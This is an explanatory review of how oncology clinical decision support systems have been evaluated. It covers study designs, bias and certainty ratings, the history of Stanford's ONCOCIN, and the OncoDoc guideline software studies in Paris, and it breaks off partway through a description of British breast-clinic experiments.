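# Clinical decision support in oncology: how it has been evaluated and what the systematic reviews found

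## What oncology decision support does and how it can be tested

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses data about a patient to give a clinician advice, a warning or a prepared order. In oncology, these systems help doctors choose between cancer treatments, check drug doses and estimate how a disease is likely to develop. Hospitals have tried them since about 1980. The earliest systems applied hand-written rules to chemotherapy. Later ones included software based on clinical guidelines, then IBM's Watson for Oncology, and most recently language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and draft recommendations in ordinary language. Systematic reviews have reached conflicting conclusions about how much these systems improve care, largely because the studies measured different things and made comparisons in different ways.

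Haynes and Wilczynski (2010), in *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*, describe how a standard system works. Someone types in the patient's characteristics, or the software retrieves them from the electronic medical record. The software matches them to a knowledge base, which usually holds clinical guidelines or the opinion of expert physicians, and generates an assessment or recommendation for that patient. The clinician receives this on a screen, by pager or as a printout in the paper chart, and chooses whether to act on it. Accurate advice therefore does not guarantee better care, because the clinician may not read it or may decide not to follow it.

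### From diagnosis to order

A treatment decision begins with tests. Bach's *Tumor Board Basics* describes the usual ones: a biopsy (a tissue sample) to identify the type of cancer, imaging to find its location and size, and blood tests to learn more about the cancer and how the patient's organs are working. Doctors use the results to assign a stage, which summarises how far the disease has spread. The type and stage determine which part of a clinical guideline applies. A clinical guideline is a set of treatment recommendations published by an expert body.

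Many cases then go to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a treatment recommendation for each patient. Some countries call it a multidisciplinary team meeting. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), in its dictionary entry *tumor board review*, lists surgeons, medical and radiation oncologists, pathologists, radiologists, genetics experts, nurses, physical therapists and social workers among those who may attend. After the meeting, a doctor discusses the recommendation with the patient and, if the patient accepts it, writes an order specifying the drugs, their doses and the days they will be given.

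Software can be used at several of these points. *Decision Support Systems in Oncology* (Walsh, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between its use by the tumour board, to help choose a treatment such as surgery or radiotherapy, and its use by the individual specialist, to help choose a technique. Software can also check a prescription when it is ordered, before the pharmacy does.

In an invented case, a 66-year-old woman has early breast cancer and a weak heart. Her hospital's guideline recommends surgery followed by chemotherapy for cancers of her type and stage. The tumour board agrees on surgery but hesitates over chemotherapy because of her heart. Before the meeting, a program could estimate her chance of relapse with and without chemotherapy. During the meeting, another could display the guideline's recommendation. If the board chooses chemotherapy, a third could check the ordered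 dose against her weight.

### Three levels of system

Those three programs differ a good deal in complexity, which is how the review literature sorts systems. *Decision time for clinical decision support systems* (O'Sullivan, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2014) introduced the scheme.

Simple systems check whether a value the clinician has entered is allowed or within a set range, or whether the patient has a known reason not to receive the drug, and they respond with an alert or reminder. Most are built into ordering software. For example, *An informatics strategy for cancer care* (2008) describes oncology record systems that automatically validate doses and warn of allergies and drug interactions as the doctor places an order.

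Prognostic calculators and automated guidelines make up the middle level. A prognostic calculator usually applies an established clinical score to the patient's details. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite as an example Adjuvant Online, a tool for decisions about adjuvant therapy (treatment given after surgery to lower the risk of relapse) in early invasive breast cancer. To automate a guideline, developers rewrite its text as rules that a computer can execute. Linking these rules to a patient's record produces a recommendation for that patient.

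Complex systems derive their advice from data. They use statistical methods or machine learning to find which features of past patients best predict a disease or an outcome, and how to combine them. O'Sullivan and colleagues give the diagnosis of prostate cancer as the oncology example. Such systems can weigh many facets of a patient at once, but they are less transparent. A simple or mid-level system can usually display the rules that led to its output. The board in the invented case could read those rules and notice that none concerns the heart, but that check is much harder with a neural network.

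The boundaries between these levels are less firm than they appear. O'Sullivan and colleagues count logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from several patient characteristics, among the complex techniques, although prognostic calculators often use similar statistics. Klarenbeek, Weekenstroo and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Higher Level Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Oncology*, merged the middle and complex levels into one "higher level" category and acknowledged that unclear descriptions could have led them to misclassify some systems as simple. Beeler, Bates and Hug (2014), in *Clinical decision support systems*, report a classification that sorts tools by function rather than complexity, from dosing support to workflow support. A review's findings about "decision support" therefore depend partly on which tools it included.

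### What a study can measure

The easiest thing to measure is concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches a reference standard. The reference standard is whatever the study treats as correct, which may be the decision of a tumour board, a doctor or a guideline. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) measured concordance for Watson for Oncology in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. Suppose a system recommends chemotherapy for the woman with the weak heart and her board decides against it. This counts as a disagreement whether the system missed her heart condition or the board was too cautious. If they had agreed, both could still have been wrong. Concordance also does not show whether the advice would have changed anything, since a system that matched the board in every case would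 never have altered a treatment.

Process outcomes measure how care is delivered, such as prescribing, workload, cost or errors. In the invented case, the software might halve the time a doctor spends preparing the patient's file for the meeting. If the board chooses chemotherapy, an alert might catch a dose calculated from an out-of-date weight. Both are real gains for a hospital, and the dose correction plausibly protects the patient. But any benefit to health has to be inferred from these measures, and the strength of that inference varies. Shorter preparation could mean less clerical work or less thought. Prescribing less of a drug is an improvement only if the patients who no longer receive it did not need it. Some studies therefore look for lower consumption with equivalent clinical outcomes, and Klarenbeek and colleagues treat these separately from studies of direct clinical benefit.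 Equivalence is hard to establish, because a study that finds no difference in survival may have had too few patients to detect one.

Guideline adherence is the share of treatment decisions that follow a published clinical guideline. It is similar to concordance measured against a guideline, but it scores the clinicians' decisions rather than the software's. When the board omits chemotherapy for the woman with the weak heart, her treatment counts as a departure from the guideline, even if any cardiologist would approve. If a new system then prompts the board to give her chemotherapy, adherence rises whether or not her heart can tolerate the drugs. The measure can also be partly circular, because many systems take their knowledge base from a guideline, and a study that scores decisions against that same guideline is close to measuring whether doctors did what the software recommended. Higher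 adherence can be counted as a benefit to patients only if there is also evidence that the guideline improves outcomes in patients like those in the study.

The remaining measure is the clinical outcome, a change in the patient's health, such as survival, infection, pain or quality of life. For this woman, it would mean whether she is alive and free of cancer in five years, whether chemotherapy gave her an infection or damaged her heart, and how well she lived in the meantime. Studies may measure only what Haynes and Wilczynski call "intermediate" clinical variables, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, which they distinguish from outcomes that matter to patients directly. In chemotherapy, a low white-cell count is an intermediate variable, while an actual infection matters directly to the patient. Clinical outcomes take years to collect and depend on much besides the treatment decision,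 so a study needs many patients and long follow-up to isolate the software's effect. A null result from a short, small study is therefore weak evidence that a system does nothing. A positive result shows that patients fared better, but not which part of the system helped or whether it would help in a hospital that works differently. Researchers also need a comparison group, because nobody can observe what would have happened to this woman under the other decision.

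### How studies make the comparison

In a retrospective comparison, researchers enter the records of past patients into the system and compare its recommendations with the decisions doctors made at the time. Most concordance studies work this way. The method is quick and puts no one at risk, but it cannot show how the advice would affect care because no clinician saw it. Timing can also distort the agreement score. If researchers enter a patient's record three years after treatment, the software may use a newer guideline than the doctors had, and any differences that result will count as disagreement.

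A before-after study compares care before and after a hospital introduces a system, without random assignment. Its main weakness is that other things change over the same period. Suppose the woman's hospital installs guideline software in March, then hires a new breast surgeon and starts auditing its tumour board in April. If adherence is higher by December, the hospital cannot tell how much each of the three changes contributed. *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, gives this problem as the reason for usually judging studies with one measurement before and one after to be at serious or critical risk of bias. An interrupted time series, which takes repeated measurements before and after the change, helps somewhat because it shows whether adherence was already rising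 before March.

Random assignment prevents confounding, the distortion that arises when something influences both which care a patient receives and how the patient fares. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024) explain in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* that it aims to balance the groups on factors that predict the outcome, such as age or severity of disease. In a trial of decision support, however, the software advises the doctor, while the investigators follow the patient. If one patient is assigned to the software group and the next to usual care, the same oncologist may treat both and carry over what the software recommended. Haynes and Wilczynski warn that this contamination makes a system look less effective than it is. Their quality scale for trials therefore awards two points for assigning whole practices, one for assigning physicians and none for assigning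 individual patients.

A cluster randomised trial assigns whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to the system or to usual care. All the doctors in the woman's clinic would then have the software, while those in the comparison clinic would not. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, identify a bias particular to this design. Staff often recruit patients after learning which group their clinic is in, which can influence whom they enrol. A clinic with the software might, for example, leave out patients with cases as complicated as hers. Chance imbalances between the groups are also more common because the number of clinics can be small.

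The analysis holds a further trap. Patients at one clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional patient there contributes less new information than a patient from elsewhere would. Higgins and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of patients by a "design effect" of approximately

1 + (M − 1) × ICC

where M is the average number of patients per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, expresses how alike patients in the same cluster are. Values of the ICC below 0.05 are typical. Take a trial with 20 clinics, 51 patients in each and an ICC of 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2, and the 1,020 patients carry about as much information as 510 independent ones. Investigators who skip the correction obtain confidence intervals that are too narrow, and may announce an effect where there is none.

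### How systematic reviews rate the evidence

A systematic review collects all the studies that bear on one question. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that reviewers fix the eligibility criteria in advance and set out their methods in a protocol, so that they cannot pick studies to suit a conclusion. They search databases, screen what they find, extract the results and judge the quality of each study. If the studies are similar enough, reviewers combine the results in a meta-analysis. If not, they describe the results in words or resort to vote counting, which counts the positive studies and ignores each study's size, quality and effect. A review's findings also depend on its eligibility criteria. Haynes and Wilczynski admitted only randomised trials, whereas Klarenbeek and colleagues also accepted before-after studies.

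Risk of bias is a reviewer's judgement of how far a study's design could have distorted its result. For non-randomised studies, Cochrane recommends a tool called ROBINS-I, whose developers released a second version, *ROBINS-I V2*, in November 2024. Reviewers using the original tool compare the study with a "target trial", the flawless and possibly hypothetical randomised trial that the study is meant to imitate. They then rate seven possible sources of bias, including confounding, missing data, the measurement of outcomes and selective reporting, as low, moderate, serious or critical. The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst of the seven, so careful measurement cannot make up for uncontrolled confounding. Sterne and colleagues define "moderate" as sound for a non-randomised study but not comparable to a good randomised trial, and "serious" as having one or more important problems.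 They consider a study at "critical" risk too problematic to provide useful evidence, and say reviewers should leave it out of any synthesis. Randomised trials have a separate tool, with the grades low risk, some concerns and high risk.

Certainty of evidence is a rating, from very low to high, of how far a body of results can be trusted. It applies to all the studies of one outcome taken together, and the usual scheme for it is GRADE. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers who have used ROBINS-I may start both at high, but they should then normally take non-randomised evidence down two levels for the lack of randomisation, which leads to the same place. They lower the rating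 further for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias in the studies;
- unexplained inconsistency between their results;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, as when a study has few patients;
- signs of publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished.

A very large effect can raise the rating.

Indirectness matters particularly for decision support. Suppose a review of before-after studies finds higher guideline adherence in hospitals like the invented patient's. This is direct evidence about whether the software changes adherence. However, adherence is only a surrogate, or stand-in, for survival, so reviewers have grounds to rate the same studies lower if the question is whether women like her live longer.

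Reviewers also disagree about blinding, the practice of concealing who received which intervention. Doctors know whether they are using a CDSS, so Klarenbeek and colleagues conclude that even a well-designed randomised trial of one will rate as low certainty. This is stricter than the Cochrane guidance, in which Schünemann and colleagues treat lack of blinding as a concern mainly for subjective outcomes. A single serious limitation usually lowers the rating by one level, which would leave an otherwise sound trial at moderate certainty. For an outcome such as death, which hardly depends on opinion, reviewers could reasonably leave the rating unchanged.

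## 1979 to 1988: ONCOCIN and the first blinded test of computer advice on chemotherapy

ONCOCIN was a program that advised doctors in Stanford University's oncology clinic on chemotherapy doses. A team led by Edward Shortliffe, who worked in both the medical and computer science departments, began building it in July 1979. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues (1981) report in *ONCOCIN* that the clinic received a first version in May 1981. The program belongs to the middle level of complexity described earlier because it applied written treatment rules to an individual patient's record.

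### What the developers learned from MYCIN

The same group had already built MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics for infections. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, and its developers thought highly of its decisions, but doctors never used it routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in the group's 1984 book on MYCIN, explains why. Most doctors seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. Consulting MYCIN was also extra work, because the doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

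Other obstacles had little to do with users. Two infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested in new computer science problems. The developers still believed they could have tested MYCIN on a ward with little more work, but they held back because they expected doctors to reject it, an expectation nobody tested. Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

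Cancer trials looked like a better fit than antibiotics because doctors had an obvious use for help. Cancer centres run many trials at once to compare treatments, and each follows a protocol, a document that specifies the drugs, the doses and the data to collect. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues wrote in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that a protocol often ran to 40 or 60 pages and could involve eight to ten drugs, and that a major centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use. Busy doctors often relied on memory instead of looking up the protocol, so some patients received too much or too little of a drug, and the trial's data had gaps.

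Protocols also made the programmers' work easier. Building MYCIN had meant drawing poorly understood knowledge out of experts who had little time. A protocol already stated most of its knowledge as "if this happens, do that" instructions. The team needed only a month to encode Stanford's most complex protocol, for oat cell carcinoma of the lung.

The documents did not cover everything. One lymphoma protocol instruction was to "consider" substituting another drug if the patient had significant toxicity from vincristine, with no guidance on how to decide. Another was simply to refer patients to the lymphoma clinic if their disease had spread. The first version of ONCOCIN contained only what the protocols stated. Stanford's oncologists later supplied rules for unusual cases, and the developers found this work much slower than encoding the documents.

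### A visit to the clinic

On clinic mornings, the computer printed a summary sheet for each scheduled patient on a protocol it covered, listing the diagnosis, the stage, the chemotherapy due and any recent abnormal results. The doctor examined the patient and then went to a terminal, where a program called the Interviewer displayed a copy of the flow sheet, the paper form the clinic had long used to record trial data. Earlier visits appeared in columns, and the doctor filled in a new column on the right.

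The team had designed this step for people who had never used a computer. Doctors entered data on a special pad of 21 keys, with the numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone. The keys for moving around the form had labels such as "Next Blank", because the consultant on the project thought "Next Field" would mean little to a newcomer. Doctors could fill in the form in any order and skip most of it. The program required only the white cell count, the platelet count and information about recent radiation therapy, which mattered most for the dose. MYCIN, by contrast, had set the order of the questions, so a doctor who knew a crucial fact had to wait to be asked for it.

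While the doctor typed, the Interviewer passed the relevant data to a second program, the Reasoner, which held the protocol as if-then rules. Each rule derived one value, such as a dose, from others, such as blood counts. A newly entered value triggered the rules that used it. If the Reasoner lacked a value it needed, it worked backwards to find rules that could supply it. Separate lists of steps, which the developers called control blocks, set the order of the work. To calculate a dose, for instance, the Reasoner first found the current "attenuated" (reduced) dose, then the units, the maximum allowed, the route and the number of days, and then scaled the dose to the patient's body surface area.

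Two of the rules that Shortliffe and colleagues print show how a dose reduction worked. Rule 75 covers patients with Hodgkin's disease on either of two drug combinations, MOPP and PAVe, who are restarting treatment after doctors abandoned a cycle. If their blood counts do not call for a reduction, the new dose is 75 percent of the previous one. For a patient who previously received 100 mg of a drug per square metre of body surface, the rule gives 75 mg per square metre. If the patient's surface area is 1.8 square metres, the Reasoner proposes 75 × 1.8 = 135 mg, provided this is below the maximum.

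If the same patient's blood counts are low, Rule 75 no longer applies. If no other rule settles the dose, the Reasoner uses Rule 78, which calculates one adjustment for low white cells and another for low platelets, and takes the lower percentage. With invented figures of 75 percent of the previous dose for white cells and 50 percent for platelets, the patient receives 50 percent, or 90 mg. Taking the lower percentage is cautious only if the percentages are the share of the dose that remains. If they were entered as the size of the cut, the same rule would choose the smaller reduction.

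The proposed doses then appeared on the flow sheet with a short justification, along with suggested tests and the interval until the next visit. The doctor could accept or change any of them, and ONCOCIN kept a record of the changes. At first it also asked for a reason for any change to a dose, which annoyed doctors who had only rounded it to suit the available pill sizes. The oncologists on the team therefore set a range for each drug within which doctors could change the dose without explaining why. Doctors also disliked being interrupted by the Interviewer's extra questions, so the programmers moved these to a later part of the form and made them optional.

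A session took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in the paper form by hand. A printer then produced a progress note for the doctor to check and sign. The developers had added the printed note at users' request and found that it immediately made the system more attractive, because doctors no longer had to dictate one.

### Rating treatments without knowing their source

During 1981 and 1982 the team designed three formal studies of ONCOCIN in the clinic, covering doctors' attitudes, the completeness and accuracy of the trial data, and the quality of treatment decisions.

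Hickam and colleagues studied treatment decisions in *The Treatment Advice of a Computer-Based Cancer Chemotherapy Protocol Advisor* (1985). Raters judged treatments recommended by ONCOCIN and treatments chosen by clinic doctors, without knowing which came from the computer. Four of the five investigators, including Shortliffe, had also helped write the 1981 paper that introduced the program. Blinding was therefore valuable, since a rater who knew the source might favour a colleague's project or mark down a computer's advice.

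The method also avoids the main weakness of concordance, because independent raters can prefer either treatment or find both acceptable. If the investigators had used the clinic doctors' decisions as the reference standard, ONCOCIN would have been marked wrong whenever a doctor misremembered the protocol and the program applied it correctly. Scoring both the doctors and the program against the text of the protocol would have worked for routine doses, but not where the protocol left the decision to the doctor.

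Their verdict is still an opinion, and blinding works only if raters cannot tell from a treatment where it came from. The early complaints about pill sizes suggest one possible clue, since a dose that no combination of tablets could make up would look like a computer's. The ratings also cannot show whether doctors would follow the advice or whether patients would do better if they did. Researchers have since used blinded raters to compare language models with tumour boards, and the same limits apply.

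In *Improvements in Data Collection Through Physician Use of a Computer-Based Chemotherapy Treatment Consultant* (1985), Kent and colleagues compared how completely doctors recorded trial data before and after ONCOCIN was introduced, and found an improvement. Completeness is a process outcome, but an important one here, because missing entries weaken the analysis of a trial.

The before-after design makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. ONCOCIN came with a new on-screen form, a printed note whose quality depended on what the doctor had entered, and a data manager who trained the doctors, kept the computer records current and was on hand whenever the system was running. Any of these could have improved the records even without treatment advice. A hospital that installed the software without the data manager might therefore see a smaller gain.

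The 1985 annual report of SUMEX, the Stanford computing resource on which the team developed ONCOCIN, states that all three studies were complete. It cites the two papers for results and gives no ratings or completeness figures. It also says the team used what it learned from the studies to revise both the program and the plans for testing the next version outside Stanford.

### Was the advice the problem?

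Shortliffe's general conclusion from these two projects became the title of his 1982 editorial, "Good Advice is Not Enough". A program also had to meet a need that doctors recognised, fit into their working day and take no extra time. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* also recommends giving doctors something useful besides advice, such as the printed notes.

The evidence for this came mostly from the developers' own experience in one clinic. They had also surveyed doctors in 1980, who ranked the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice program. Some of those doctors had come to Stanford for a tutorial on artificial intelligence, although the survey included a comparison group from the surrounding area. Doctors who have never used a program may also be poor judges of what will make them use it. In the clinic, the feature that appealed to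 them most immediately spared them dictation. Later studies examined the same problem in tools that tested well but went unused.

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) made a more fundamental criticism in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They observed that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians, despite decades of promises, and attributed much of this to the rules themselves. Rules look independent, but each can affect the others, so their author has to anticipate every interaction. Adding knowledge to a large system can therefore disrupt parts that used to work. Schwartz and colleagues also argued that rules capture what experts do but not why they do it. Rule-based programs had succeeded in tasks such as finding faults in telephone lines, where the field was narrow and an occasional mistake was tolerable.

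These criticisms may apply less to ONCOCIN. The article was mainly about diagnosis and cited ONCOCIN only as an example of work on criticising a doctor's plan, which it described as far easier for a program than creating one. Chemotherapy protocols are also a much narrower field than internal medicine, and the Stanford team had taken precautions against some of the faults. Control blocks gave the program an explicit order of work, each rule applied only in a stated context, such as a particular disease or protocol, and the team had developed software to check the rules for gaps and contradictions.

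The complaint about missing reasons is more damaging. Rule 75 reduces a dose to 75 percent, but nothing in it represents the bone marrow, which makes blood cells and which chemotherapy damages. The rule is adequate for the kind of patient the protocol's authors had in mind, but the program cannot work out whether 75 percent is still sensible for an unusual one. Shortliffe's group had recognised this limit before the article appeared. By 1985 it was developing a companion program, ONYX, for patients whose condition ruled out the standard plan, and the first test of its simulation software was a model of how chemotherapy drugs affect the bone marrow.

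The two explanations are compatible, because Shortliffe was describing why doctors might ignore a program whose advice was sound, and Schwartz and colleagues were describing why advice on a wide range of problems was not yet reliable. The recorded limits on ONCOCIN's use were mostly practical. The clinic version ran on a computer shared with other researchers, and SUMEX reported in 1985 that the team could not guarantee a reasonable response time. The team had therefore confined the program largely to the lymphoma clinics, on three mornings a week, and a weekly breast cancer clinic.

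### What became of ONCOCIN

The team chose to rebuild the program for single-user workstations instead of adding protocols to the old version. An equipment grant from Xerox brought its total of suitable machines to 15. According to the 1988 report of SUMEX-AIM, the computing resource, the original program was used in the clinic from 1981 to 1985, and its replacement arrived in mid-1986. The new version was a completely different program, with a graphical display and a new way of representing knowledge. Its protocols came from OPAL, a tool that let oncologists enter protocols by filling in forms on a screen, without needing a programmer to translate for them.

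Wider use came more slowly than the developers had hoped. In 1984 they expected to integrate ONCOCIN fully into the Stanford clinic within a few years, and in 1985 they were seeking support to install it in private oncology offices in San Jose and Fresno. The 1988 report still describes getting the system into clinical settings as a research topic. By then much of the work had moved beyond cancer. Mark Musen, a doctoral student in the group, had built PROTEGE, a program that generated tools like OPAL for other fields of medicine. The team had tried it on trials of high blood pressure treatments.

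## 1995 to 2015: guideline software and electronic chemotherapy orders

ONCOCIN worked from trial protocols, which read like instructions. Most cancer patients are not in a trial, and their doctors rely on clinical guidelines, which leave more to the doctor's judgement. From the late 1990s, groups in France and Britain turned breast cancer guidelines into software and tested it with practising doctors. During the same period, hospitals began moving chemotherapy prescriptions from paper to ordering systems that check each dose.

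### A guideline as a tree of questions

Séroussi, Bouaud and Antoine (2001) argue that written guidelines had little effect on practice because doctors could not easily apply them to a particular patient during a consultation. Their program, OncoDoc, rearranged a breast cancer guideline as a decision tree. Each answer the doctor picks determines the next question, and the final answer leads to a list of the treatments the guideline recommends for patients with that combination of features.

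The questions cover the patient's own and family history, her general condition and the tumour's characteristics. Delourme, Redjdal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models*, describe the later version, OncoDoc2, as having 69 clinical parameters and 2,305 possible paths, all for breast cancer that has not spread to distant organs.

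ONCOCIN applied its rules to the data automatically, whereas OncoDoc left the doctor to interpret each patient's condition. OncoDoc's designers chose this because guidelines contain imprecise terms and nobody can list in advance every situation in which a recommendation applies. For the invented 66-year-old with early breast cancer and a weak heart, one question in the tree might be whether her general condition allows chemotherapy. Her doctor would decide whether the heart problem is serious enough to answer no. The program therefore does not need a rule for every heart condition, but two doctors can follow different paths through the tree for the same woman.

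The design also gives the doctor many chances to make a mistake. When Delourme and colleagues replayed 200 of the tree's past cases, they had to answer 3,142 questions, or about 16 per patient. If a doctor answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of answering all 16 correctly is 44 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, it is 85 percent. Some errors are harmless because different paths can lead to the same treatment.

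### Adherence before and after

The first of the two main before-after studies took place at the Institut Gustave Roussy, a cancer centre near Paris. Doctors made an initial treatment decision, consulted OncoDoc and then made a final one. They recorded 127 decisions over four months. Adherence to the guideline was 61.4 percent for the initial decisions and 85.0 percent for the final ones. *A before-after study using OncoDoc* reports that doctors changed their prescription in 31 percent of cases, or about 39 decisions. The number that followed the guideline rose by about 30, so not every change increased adherence.

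Because the same doctor judged the same patient twice, new staff or a new audit could not explain the difference between the two decisions. But the second decision always came after more thought. The 16 questions are a useful checklist even without a recommendation at the end, and the study had no comparison group that answered them without seeing the advice. Doctors who knew they would get a second chance may also have taken less care over the first decision. The study scored both decisions against OncoDoc's own recommendations, so the 85 percent measures how often doctors ended up agreeing with the program.

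The second study followed the tumour board at Tenon hospital in Paris, which began using OncoDoc2 routinely in its meetings. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* that adherence to the local guideline rose from 79.2 percent to 93.4 percent in a study of 316 cases. *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007) attributes most of the earlier departures from the guideline to missing steps in the treatment plan. These omissions became much rarer once the board used the software.

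Software could plausibly help in this way, since a board that sees the whole plan on a screen is less likely to leave out part of it. But suppose that, without the software, a board would agree on surgery and radiotherapy and record nothing about hormone therapy. If the oncologist would have prescribed it anyway, the software improves the record without changing the treatment. A score based on the board's decisions would be the same for a patient who would otherwise have missed the drug.

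The Tenon study also had no comparison hospital, so other changes in the same period could have contributed to the improvement. The improvement lasted. *Which breast cancer decisions remain non-compliant with guidelines* examines 1,624 decisions about invasive cancers from 2007 to 2009 and finds that 8.3 percent departed from the guideline. Short-lived enthusiasm for a new tool is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a lasting change in how the board worked remains plausible. Wu and colleagues list the remaining 91.7 percent as the software's concordance with the board. This figure is not comparable with concordance in a retrospective study, because the Tenon board could see the software's recommendation when it decided.

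The next step was a cluster randomised trial. In its registration, *Impact of OncoDoc2 on Guideline Compliance in the Management of Breast Cancer*, the public hospital group Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris planned to assign six centres to OncoDoc2 or usual practice, after measuring each centre's adherence to guidelines at the start. It expected 70 percent adherence without the software and 90 percent with it. The trial ran from December 2008 to April 2011, and the group lists its enrolment as 816 patients.

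Random assignment deals with many of the problems at Tenon, but with only three boards in each group, one unusually careful board could shift the result. The boards with the software also had to justify every departure from its recommendation. This requirement may raise adherence regardless of what the software recommends, so the trial measures the combined effect of the software and the requirement.

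One analysis of the trial, *Which patients may benefit from the use of a decision support system*, searched for combinations of patient features associated with following or departing from the guideline. Fewer combinations were associated with departures in the OncoDoc2 group. Combinations that led to departures without the software led to adherence when it was used, except where medical evidence was lacking. These findings support a real effect, but the number of combinations does not show how many more decisions followed the guideline.

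The rest of the evidence on OncoDoc is less rigorous. Ricci-Cabello, Carvallo-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers' compliance*, found 12 studies of software meant to improve adherence to breast cancer guidelines, and 11 of them concerned OncoDoc or OncoDoc2. They classed nine of those 11 as case studies and two as before-after studies without a control group.

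### Wrong answers and wrong advice

OncoDoc2's developers later checked how boards at three hospitals in the Paris area had used it, comparing the path each board took through the tree with the path correct answers would have produced. Boards used the system properly in 33.9 percent of 557 decisions, improperly in 36.8 percent, and not at all in 29.3 percent. Adherence was 94.2 percent when they used it properly, 80.0 percent when they used it improperly and 90.2 percent when they did not use it. Klarenbeek and colleagues cite these results as a warning about improper use and repeat the original researchers' conclusion that not using the system was better than using it improperly.

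That conclusion assumes that the three groups of cases were equally difficult, which they may not have been. A complicated patient is harder to describe in a fixed set of answers and more likely to need treatment that the guideline does not recommend, so difficult cases could lead to both the navigation errors and the departures from the guideline. Boards may also have skipped the software when the answer was obvious, which would make the decisions made without it look good.

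*Physicians' Attitudes Towards the Advice of a Guideline-Based Decision Support System*, by Bouaud, Spano and colleagues, helps to separate these explanations. It gives figures for the 394 decisions in which boards used OncoDoc2, and the totals match the percentages above closely enough that the data are almost certainly the same. Data entry errors led the program to give wrong advice in 21.3 percent of these decisions. Combining the two sets of results shows in how many of these cases the board still reached an acceptable recommendation.

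| How the board used OncoDoc2 | Decisions | Followed the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct navigation | 189 | 178 (94.2%) |
| Incorrect navigation, advice still acceptable | 121 | 109 (90.1%) |
| Incorrect navigation, advice wrong | 84 | 55 (65.5%) |
| No use | 163 | 147 (90.2%) |

Boards that navigated the program incorrectly but still received acceptable advice followed the guideline as often as boards that did not use the program. Nearly all the loss in compliance was in the 84 decisions where the program gave wrong advice. In 18 of those, the board followed the advice, which Bouaud and colleagues attribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If the 205 decisions with incorrect navigation had followed the guideline at the 90.2 percent rate seen without the software, 21 more would have complied. The 18 decisions that followed wrong advice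 nearly account for that gap.

This makes misuse a plausible cause of worse decisions but does not prove that it was the cause. Suppose a board member misreads a pathology report and thinks the tumour is smaller than it is. The board enters the wrong size and agrees when OncoDoc2 recommends treatment for a small tumour, but it would probably have chosen the same treatment without a computer. In another 11 decisions, boards rejected the wrong advice and still departed from the guideline, which seems better explained by difficult cases than by misuse. Guidelines also do not cover every case. Wu and colleagues report that Oncoguide, a Dutch decision-tree program, disagreed with the tumour board in 19 percent of 109 colorectal cancer cases, and that no guideline recommendation existed for 92 percent of the cases in dispute.

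Both explanations are probably partly right. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by giving boards the same cases with correct and deliberately incorrect entries, which would hold case difficulty constant. The benefit of using OncoDoc2 correctly is also uncertain. Correct use was 4 percentage points better than no use, but if the decisions are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better.

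Delourme and colleagues, whose team includes OncoDoc's developers, say that usability problems eventually ended its routine use. To spare clinicians from navigating the decision tree, they tried having language models answer its questions from written patient summaries. The best combination, two small models called Mistral 7B and OpenChat 7B, answered 75.6 percent of questions correctly in a final set of 30 patients, but only five of the 30 resulting recommendations (16.7 percent) matched the reference standard. Models of that size are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do. In addition, the reference standard was the path that clinicians had taken through the tree, and the study of improper use suggests that this path is often wrong.

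### The British experiments

A group at Cancer Research UK instead developed software that stored guideline-based arguments for and against each option and displayed them beside its recommendation. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006) tested a version for triple assessment, the clinic visit at which specialists investigate a breast symptom with a physical examination, imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. The program covered four decisions: the patient's genetic risk, which scans to order, which type of biopsy to do, and whether to refer, follow up or discharge her.

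The researchers wrote 15 cases based on real patients and recruited 24 breast clinicians from hospitals in south-east England. Each clinician worked through five cases with the program's recommendations switched on and five different cases with them switched off. When they were on, the program marked recommended options with green ticks and the others with red crosses, and clinicians could read its reasons and overrule it. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either, and used each set of cases equally often in both.

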